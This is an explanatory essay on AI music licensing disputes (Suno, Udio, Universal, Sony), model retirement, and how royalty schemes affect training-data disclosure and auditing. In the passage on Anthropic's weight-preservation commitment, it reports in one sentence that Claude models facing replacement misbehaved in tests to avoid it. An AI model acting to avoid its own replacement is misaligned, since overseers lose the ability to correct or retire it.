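Warner, Universal and Sony sued Suno in June 2024. Warner settled in November 2025 and agreed to license its music. According to the companies' press release, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*, Suno would launch licensed models in 2026, and "the current models will be deprecated" at that point. Suno also agreed to end downloads for customers on the free plan and set a monthly cap for paying customers. It had raised $250 million from investors days before the settlement, so it could afford to train new models.

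Suno launched v6, its new generation of models, on 9 September 2026. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Music Business Worldwide that the company had trained v6 from scratch and would retire the previous models the same day. The training data came from licensed music and Suno's users, with nothing from Universal or Sony. Warner chose which of its recordings to supply. BMG and the music distributor Believe had also signed deals by then, and Suno was starting to add their music.

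Suno began sharing revenue with these partners on launch day, and they decide how to divide the money among their artists. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* reports that Brody would not disclose the terms and that Suno's revenue was more than $300 million a year as of February. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers (Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*). Neither Warner nor BMG has disclosed how much it will get, according to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*.

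If Suno had been free to choose, the revenue share would have given it a reason to keep its old models because, as in the table, a developer keeps more of the revenue from a model on which it owes no royalty. Suno had trained its old models without licences and, as far as anyone has reported, paid the labels no royalty on them. Suppose it owed 20% of the revenue from v6 alone. If half of its $300 million in revenue came from songs made with the old models, it would owe $30 million instead of $60 million, and it could influence the split by deciding which model customers saw first. Retiring the old models removed that option and meant that nobody had to decide how much of a monthly subscription came from each model.

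The labels' lawsuits would not have had the same effect without a settlement. US copyright law allows a court to award damages within a fixed range for each work infringed, so the total doesn't grow with each new song a customer generates, as a royalty would. Running the old models for another year might still have made a jury less sympathetic.

Suno's customers had another reason to want new models. In April 2026 Believe refused to distribute songs made with the models Suno had at the time. It now accepts songs made with the new ones, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*. Musicians will pay less for a generator if they can't release the songs they make with it. In the chatbot example, if the old model's revenue fell from $1.00 to $0.75 for a similar reason, the developer would keep $0.15 from it and would switch to the replacement even if there were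 no royalty.

Suno hasn't said publicly whether it will keep the weights of its old models. Its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, wrote in *Introducing v6* (2026) that the company would "retire" the models, which doesn't commit it to deleting the weights. Suno may not be free to delete them at the moment, because companies involved in a US lawsuit generally have to keep relevant evidence, and the old weights are probably relevant to what Suno copied.

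### The dispute over v6

Universal and Sony sued Suno again on 18 September, nine days after the launch. Their original case names 560 recordings. The new one lists 60,202 that the labels identified after gaining access to Suno's training data, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). At the maximum of $150,000 per work, damages would reach about $9 billion, well above investors' $5.4 billion valuation of Suno in June. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*, Suno argues in the original case that any infringement was innocent, which could reduce damages to as little as $200 per work. At that rate, damages in the new case would be about $12 million.

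The labels also want to stop Suno from using v6. They allege that Suno distilled it from the old models, and they call it "the fruit of the same poisoned tree" (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*). They rely partly on a podcast in which Shulman described v6 as building on the outputs, experience and user data of earlier versions. If a court agreed with them, Suno might have to retire the replacement too.

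Suno calls the claims fundamentally flawed. It generates two versions of every song a customer requests, and it told Music Business Worldwide that the user data behind v6 is a record of which version people preferred, not the audio they uploaded. In a follow-up article, *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors*, Schwarzkopp reads a later statement from Suno as confirming that the company trained v6 on old outputs. That seems to go further than the statement, which mentions licensed content, contributions and preferences from Suno's community, and what the team had learned.

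How much of Universal's catalogue passed into v6 depends on how Suno used its customers' preferences. If Suno trained v6 to imitate the songs that customers chose, v6 would have learned from the old models' music, and indirectly from the recordings used to train those models. If Suno only learned that people like a shorter introduction or a louder chorus, much less of the catalogue would have passed into v6. Even then, every pair of songs that customers compared came from the old models.

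Brody attributes the improvement in v6 mostly to research and tuning, not training data. If he is right, a developer can retire a model over its data without losing much quality, and Universal's refusal to license its catalogue does Suno little harm. He has an obvious interest in persuading Universal of this, just as the labels have an interest in arguing that v6 is good only because of what Suno took from them. Comparing v6 with a model trained on the same licensed music but no user data would help settle the question, but only Suno could do that.

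On 30 October Suno asked the court to pause the new case until the judge rules on fair use in the original one. Requests for that ruling are not due until 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno can therefore probably keep v6 in service until at least mid-2027.

### Udio's closed platform

Udio, Suno's main rival, settled with Universal in October 2025 and has since signed deals with Warner, Kobalt and Merlin, which licenses music for independent labels. Udio runs a "walled garden", in which customers can't download the songs they make or release them elsewhere. According to Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with “music industry partners”* (2026), Udio won Universal over by agreeing to replace its general song generator with a service for remixing tracks by participating artists. Suno wants to offer both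 kinds of service, which may be why Universal is still suing it. Sony has not settled with either company, and in July 2026 it sued Udio a second time, over 30,117 recordings (Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*).

A closed platform gives labels more control over a retired model's songs. When Suno retired its old models, songs customers had already downloaded stayed in circulation. Udio can remove a model's songs along with the model. Because every play happens on Udio's servers, it could also pay royalties on listening, so a song could keep earning money for rightsholders after Udio retires the model that made it.

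That control harms customers. Udio switched off downloads when it settled with Universal, and after complaints it gave customers 48 hours to save their songs. A musician who had planned to release an album made with Udio was hurt more by losing downloads than by any change of model.

### Other reasons to retire or keep a model

Developers regularly retire models even when they owe no royalties on them. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Newer models are often better and sometimes cheaper to run, so a company with limited chips has a reason to move its customers to them.

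Safety can also be a reason to withdraw a model. OpenAI's GPT-4o became known for flattering its users, and critics worried about its effect on vulnerable people. But many users were attached to it, and when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, complaints led the company to restore it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. With so little use, a royalty would hardly have affected the decision.

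Business customers often test their software against one version of a model and don't want it to change. Anthropic promises them at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Customers who need an old version will also pay more for it, which can keep it in service despite a royalty. If the developer in the table owed 30% on the old model only, it could raise the price from $1.00 to $1.20 and keep $0.24, more than the $0.20 it would keep from the replacement. Customers would bear part of the royalty through the higher price.

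Researchers need old models to repeat earlier experiments. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model that about a hundred research papers had used. After researchers objected, the company kept it available to them. A developer that paid for training data with a share of revenue would owe nothing for free research access, but a minimum fee per output could make such access expensive, so a licence with a minimum fee should exempt free research use.

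Anthropic has gone further than most developers in keeping models after retiring them. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released or uses significantly within the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research, users' attachment to particular models and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It was also concerned about safety, because in some tests Claude models facing replacement had misbehaved to avoid it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users.

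A usage-linked royalty wouldn't interfere with this commitment, since Anthropic would owe nothing on weights it only stored. But if a publisher required Anthropic to delete any model trained on its books when the licence expired, Anthropic would have to break its promise or train without the books. The two sides could agree that Anthropic would stop serving the model but keep the weights for research. A music publisher might still refuse, because if the weights contain copies of its songs, the developer would be keeping those copies without a licence. The Munich court found that the models' weights contained copies of the famous songs in GEMA's lawsuits against OpenAI and Suno.

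## Effects on disclosure and audit

Universal and Sony could name 60,202 recordings in their second suit against Suno only because the first suit had given them access to Suno's training data. Most rightsholders never get such access and must rely on what the developer reports. The payment formula affects how much the developer must report, who could check the figures, and what the developer gains by leaving something out.

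### What each scheme must reveal

| Scheme | What a checker must see | Who could check | How the developer could pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | The payment | The rightsholder | Train more models than the licence allows |
| Levy on revenue | Sales in the country or region | A tax authority | Book sales elsewhere, or call an AI feature free |
| Revenue share | Sales accounts and the rule for dividing package prices | An accountant | Assign revenue to other products |
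| Fee per output | Logs of all outputs, including free ones | An accountant and an engineer | Leave out free outputs |
| Fee per retrieval | Logs of every use, including uses of stored copies | The publisher for visits to its own site, otherwise an auditor | Leave out answers written from stored copies |
| Attribution | The training works, the weights in service and a sample of outputs | A specialist with the developer's cooperation | Omit works, or shift credit to free ones |

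A publisher paid a fixed fee can confirm the amount from its bank account, but it can't easily check limits on use. If the licence covers one model and the developer trains three, only the training records show the breach.

A revenue share is calculated from financial accounts, which developers already prepare for investors and tax authorities. Total revenue is therefore fairly easy to verify, and disputes tend to be about how much of a bundle's price to attribute to the licensed product, as they were with Spotify.

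Logs of outputs are harder to check. An auditor can compare paid outputs with customers' invoices, but free outputs have no invoices. If the minimum fee were two cents per song, a developer that left five million free songs out of its report would save $100,000.

Attribution requires the most disclosure and auditing. Keating and colleagues showed that further training could lower authors' pay, but they ruled out simpler tricks, such as relabelling the books or submitting a decoy model. A real auditor couldn't rule these out. It could send the same requests to the public service and to the copy it was given, then compare the responses. But it would need the training records to prove that the developer trained on a novel, because the author's own copy doesn't prove that. A real developer would also see its bill after each audit and could learn which kinds of training lowered it.

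### Why developers disclose little about training data

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. Twenty of the points are for disclosures about data, including the main sources of each kind of data and the compensation for licensed data. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

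Part of the fall in scores comes from a stricter test, which changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models. IBM scored 95 overall, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Business customers probably ask more questions about legal risk than individual consumers do.

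The risk of lawsuits is the most obvious reason developers don't disclose their training data. A developer that published a list of the works it trained on would help every owner of those works sue, as Suno's data helped Universal and Sony.

Developers also treat the choice of data as a trade secret. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI argued in its lawsuit against California over the law that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming secrecy over material it obtained from other people. But a company's customer list can be a trade secret even if every name on it appears in a phone book, and the same reasoning could cover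 a selection of web pages. That reasoning is much harder to apply to a general description of the selection.

Contracts add to the secrecy. Suno wouldn't disclose its terms with Warner, and the Internet Licensing Collective wouldn't disclose what Yahoo pays. Rightsholders may want secrecy as much as developers do, because a publisher that accepted a low price doesn't want its next customer to know.

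A licence that releases past claims makes it safer for a developer to disclose its training data, but mostly to the owner who signs. Suppose a developer trained a music generator on the catalogues of 20 labels, each of which could bring a $10 million claim if it found out. Licences with five of them would remove $50 million of risk, but publishing the full list would still expose the developer to $150 million in claims from the other 15. The developer could therefore safely show each licensor the entries for its own catalogue long before it could safely publish the full list.

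A class settlement removes some of the legal risk of disclosing training data, because it binds every member who doesn't opt out. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books came with a searchable public list of titles, which authors needed to file claims. A levy that ended all claims over training, like the one Arthur Mensch proposed, would remove the legal risk of publishing such a list, but developers would still have a commercial reason for secrecy.

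### What the law makes developers publish

Some governments require disclosure whether or not the developer pays anyone. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and describe their scraped, licensed, user and synthetic data. For scraped data, they must list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, or fewer if the developer is small. They need only state whether they have licences from rightsholders and for which kinds of content. The duty already applies to new models, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

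A news site on the list learns that the developer scraped it, but not how much of its text the developer used. The template gives the total amount of text only in broad ranges, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Suppose a €100 million pool paid owners in proportion to the text they supplied, and the developer had trained on 50 million tokens from the site. Within that range, the site's payment could be anywhere from €500 to €5 million. A site outside the top 10% isn't on the list, so it couldn't show that it had a claim.

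California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a general range), whether the data includes copyrighted works, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of it. A novelist might learn that a developer used a collection of books, some under copyright, but not whether hers was among them.

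xAI sued to stop the law, relying on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains. These protect free speech, private property and due process. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law during the case, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, a law firm's analysis, cautions that he didn't rule the law constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and CAIDP expected a decision by the end of the year. A win for xAI would threaten more than this one law, because a royalty scheme that published developers' data would face the same objection.

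Bills in Congress would make developers disclose more about their training data. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records if they believe in good faith that it trained on their work. If the developer didn't comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work. The Foundation Model Transparency Act, which draws on Stanford's transparency index, would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure standards.

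The TRAIN Act comes closest to providing the information needed to calculate a payment. A publisher that knew which of its books a developer had used could calculate a fee per book. It could also calculate its part of a pool that pays by the number of works, if it knew the total number. It still couldn't calculate a revenue share or an attribution payment. The records would go only to the owner who asked, so the public wouldn't see them.

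These rules all concern training, so they don't help a publisher whose payment depends on how often a chatbot retrieves its articles. Publishers can sometimes get that information through a regulator. In July 2026, France's competition authority ordered Meta to resume negotiating with publishers and give them data on remuneration within 15 days (Rijo, 2026, *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*). In 2024 the same authority fined Google €250 million, partly for using publishers' articles in its chatbot without telling them.

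### The SPUR standard for reporting use

Publishers have started to write their own rules for usage reports. SPUR, a publishers' group that the BBC helped to found in March 2026, released version 1.0 of its Content Telemetry Standard on 2 October. Telemetry here means automatic reports from an AI system to the content's owner. Later that month, a coalition of seven European and Canadian publishers' associations called the standard "a practical foundation" for accountability (Business Wire, *Transatlantic Coalition*, 2026).

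Under the standard, the system reports five events: when it retrieves an article, when the article enters the material used to write an answer, when the answer cites it, when the answer shows part of it, and when the user responds, for example by clicking a link. The final version also covers images, video and audio, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*.

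These reports would include uses of stored copies, which don't appear in a publisher's own server logs. David Buttle led much of the work on the standard and had earlier worked on the Financial Times' deal with OpenAI. He told the media journalist Ulrike Langer that the early deals weren't built around usage data, so publishers set their prices without it.

Usage reports also depend on what counts as a use. COUNTER, which sets the rules for how academic publishers report journal use to libraries, has begun to cover AI. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Making AI Use of Scholarly Content Traceable, Measurable, and Trustworthy* (2026), COUNTER has so far focused on content that ends up in the final answer. Suppose a chatbot retrieves 20 articles, passes eight to the model and draws on three. SPUR's events would record 20 retrievals and eight uses as source material, while COUNTER's approach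 would record three uses. At half a cent a use, the bill would be 10 cents, 4 cents or 1.5 cents. COUNTER's figure seems the fairest measure of value, but the developer has to judge which articles the answer drew on, whereas software can count retrievals and uses as source material.

No AI company had committed to the standard when it came out. SPUR invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join an advisory board, which is a smaller commitment than sending reports. The start-ups TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS, which handle licensing or access between publishers and AI companies, plan to build the standard into their products, according to Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?*. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have begun to introduce their own usage reports, so each decides what to count.

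Some publishers see little need for any of this. Le Monde receives guaranteed payments from OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, and its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, asked at a publishers' congress why he should pay fees to sit in the passenger seat. Buttle replied that such deals mainly protect AI companies from lawsuits and give publishers "the illusion of control". Dreyfus is right while his contracts last, because guaranteed payments don't depend on usage data. But when he negotiates a renewal, only the AI company will know how much its chatbot relied on Le Monde.

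### Audit clauses and clearing bodies

SPUR acknowledged in its draft that four of the five events have no independent observer. The company that would owe the money reports them, and a cryptographic signature would prove only who sent a report, not that it was true or complete. Buttle proposes putting audit rights into licences and letting intermediaries do the checking.

An audit clause in an ordinary royalty contract typically lets the rightsholder send an independent accountant, bound by confidentiality, once a year to inspect the payer's records from the last few years. The payer covers the accountant's fee only if the underpayment exceeds a threshold, often 5% or 10%. If a developer owed $6 million a year and the threshold were 5%, it could underpay by $240,000, or 4%, and the rightsholder would still have to pay for the audit.

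Requiring a developer to repay only the shortfall is a weak deterrent. Suppose the same developer understates its revenue by 10%, which saves it $600,000, and has a one-in-five chance of an audit for that year. If it only has to repay the shortfall when audited, it gains $480,000 on average. Removing that gain would take a penalty of four times the shortfall, or $2.4 million, on top of the repayment. Alternatively, an audit every five years could cover all five years, so the developer would gain only the interest-free use of the money until it repaid it.

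Small owners can't afford to use audit rights on their own. A songwriter who is owed $20,000 a year and suspects a 10% shortfall might have to pay an accountant $50,000 to recover $2,000. A clearing body that receives every developer's reports and pays every owner could spread that cost. The MLC does this for streaming, and COUNTER requires publishers to have independent auditors check their reports regularly. The Internet Licensing Collective may take on a similar role for AI, but no established body yet verifies what AI companies report.

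Such a body could check the developer's logs by posing as a customer. It could ask a chatbot questions that lead to its members' articles, then check whether the developer reported each citation in the answers. If the developer left out 5% of uses at random, 100 test questions would have a more than 99% chance of exposing at least one omission. Uses without a citation are harder to detect. A publisher could plant a harmless detail that appears nowhere else, such as the name of an invented street, and look for it in answers, although the detail might also have reached the model through training. These tests would cost very little, but a developer that recognised the test accounts could accurately report the uses from those accounts and leave out all others.

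Some use will escape the standard regardless of the contract terms. SPUR's technical lead, Alex Springer, points out that companies can get articles quickly from scraping services such as Exa and Parallel, some of which offer free credits, while a licence takes much longer to negotiate. An AI product that buys an article's text from such a service may never contact the publisher's site, and the publisher has no contract with the developer under which to audit that use.

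### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Storing the records is cheap. A chatbot that consulted two articles for each of 100 million answers a month would generate a billion events if all five occurred every time, which is the most possible. At 500 bytes each, they would take up 500 gigabytes and cost about $12 a month to store at the price used earlier for model weights. Building the software and checking its reports would cost far more. For attribution, the checking alone could use up much of the money, because a specialist has to analyse the model's weights and repeat the work for each new model.

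Users' privacy is a more serious concern, because a question to a chatbot can be very personal. SPUR's reports can leave out the question but still reveal it. Suppose a local newspaper learns that one answer drew on its articles about divorce lawyers, women's shelters and personal bankruptcy, and a minute later a logged-in subscriber arrives from the chatbot to read the one about lawyers. The newspaper can now guess the rest of her question. SPUR Coalition's *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile*, an early draft, makes it easier to match reports to readers because it calls for each event to be reported separately and in real time. It also lets a licence set a minimum for what a developer must report, but not a maximum.

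Publishers' and developers' comments on the draft led to stronger privacy protections, according to IMA's *SPUR expands global publisher coalition as work accelerates on AI standards*. Daily totals would protect users even better, but an auditor couldn't then trace a single test question through the report. To solve this, the intermediary could keep the separate events and send publishers only totals, but it would then hold sensitive data about a very large number of people and need strong security.

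Publishers that pooled their usage reports could also estimate how many people use a developer's chatbot and how often it looks things up. The draft profile limits this by routing events through an intermediary that shows each publisher only its own events. An attribution auditor would hold much more valuable secrets, including the model's weights, and one that served several developers would be an obvious target for hackers. Letting the auditor work only on the developer's own computers would reduce that risk, but the auditor would then depend more on the company it was checking.

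### Whether payment by use brings transparency

Whether usage-linked royalties force developers to reveal what they trained on, as supporters often hope, depends on what the payment is based on. A developer can pay a levy on revenue, or GEMA's percentage of income, in full without naming a single work.

Attribution requires developers to disclose far more, but perhaps only to one private auditor bound to secrecy. A songwriter might then be told that her catalogue had earned $14.20, and be no better able to question the figure than the publishers in Google's pilot, who get one unexplained monthly figure. She would have to trust the auditor, whom the developer might be paying. A collecting society could improve on this by publishing its method, its measured error rates and the total it paid to each class of owner, without exposing anyone's weights. People who want to see the training data for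 other reasons, such as researchers looking for bias or private medical records, would still have no access to it.

Payment can reduce openness, because a charge for each documented work discourages developers from keeping records and from publishing them. Under a flat levy that also ended legal claims over training, a developer could publish its sources at little risk but would gain nothing by doing so. A legislature would therefore have to require disclosure as a condition of the legal protection.

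The EU already has most of what such a condition would need. If its template required every domain and the number of tokens taken from each, the news site with 50 million tokens could look up its own figure and the total. If the total were 5 trillion, anyone could calculate that the site's share of the €100 million pool was €1,000. Developers' crawlers already log which sites they visit, so compiling the list would mostly require adding up existing records. The list would also show competitors the exact mixture of sources, which is the kind of information xAI went to court to protect.
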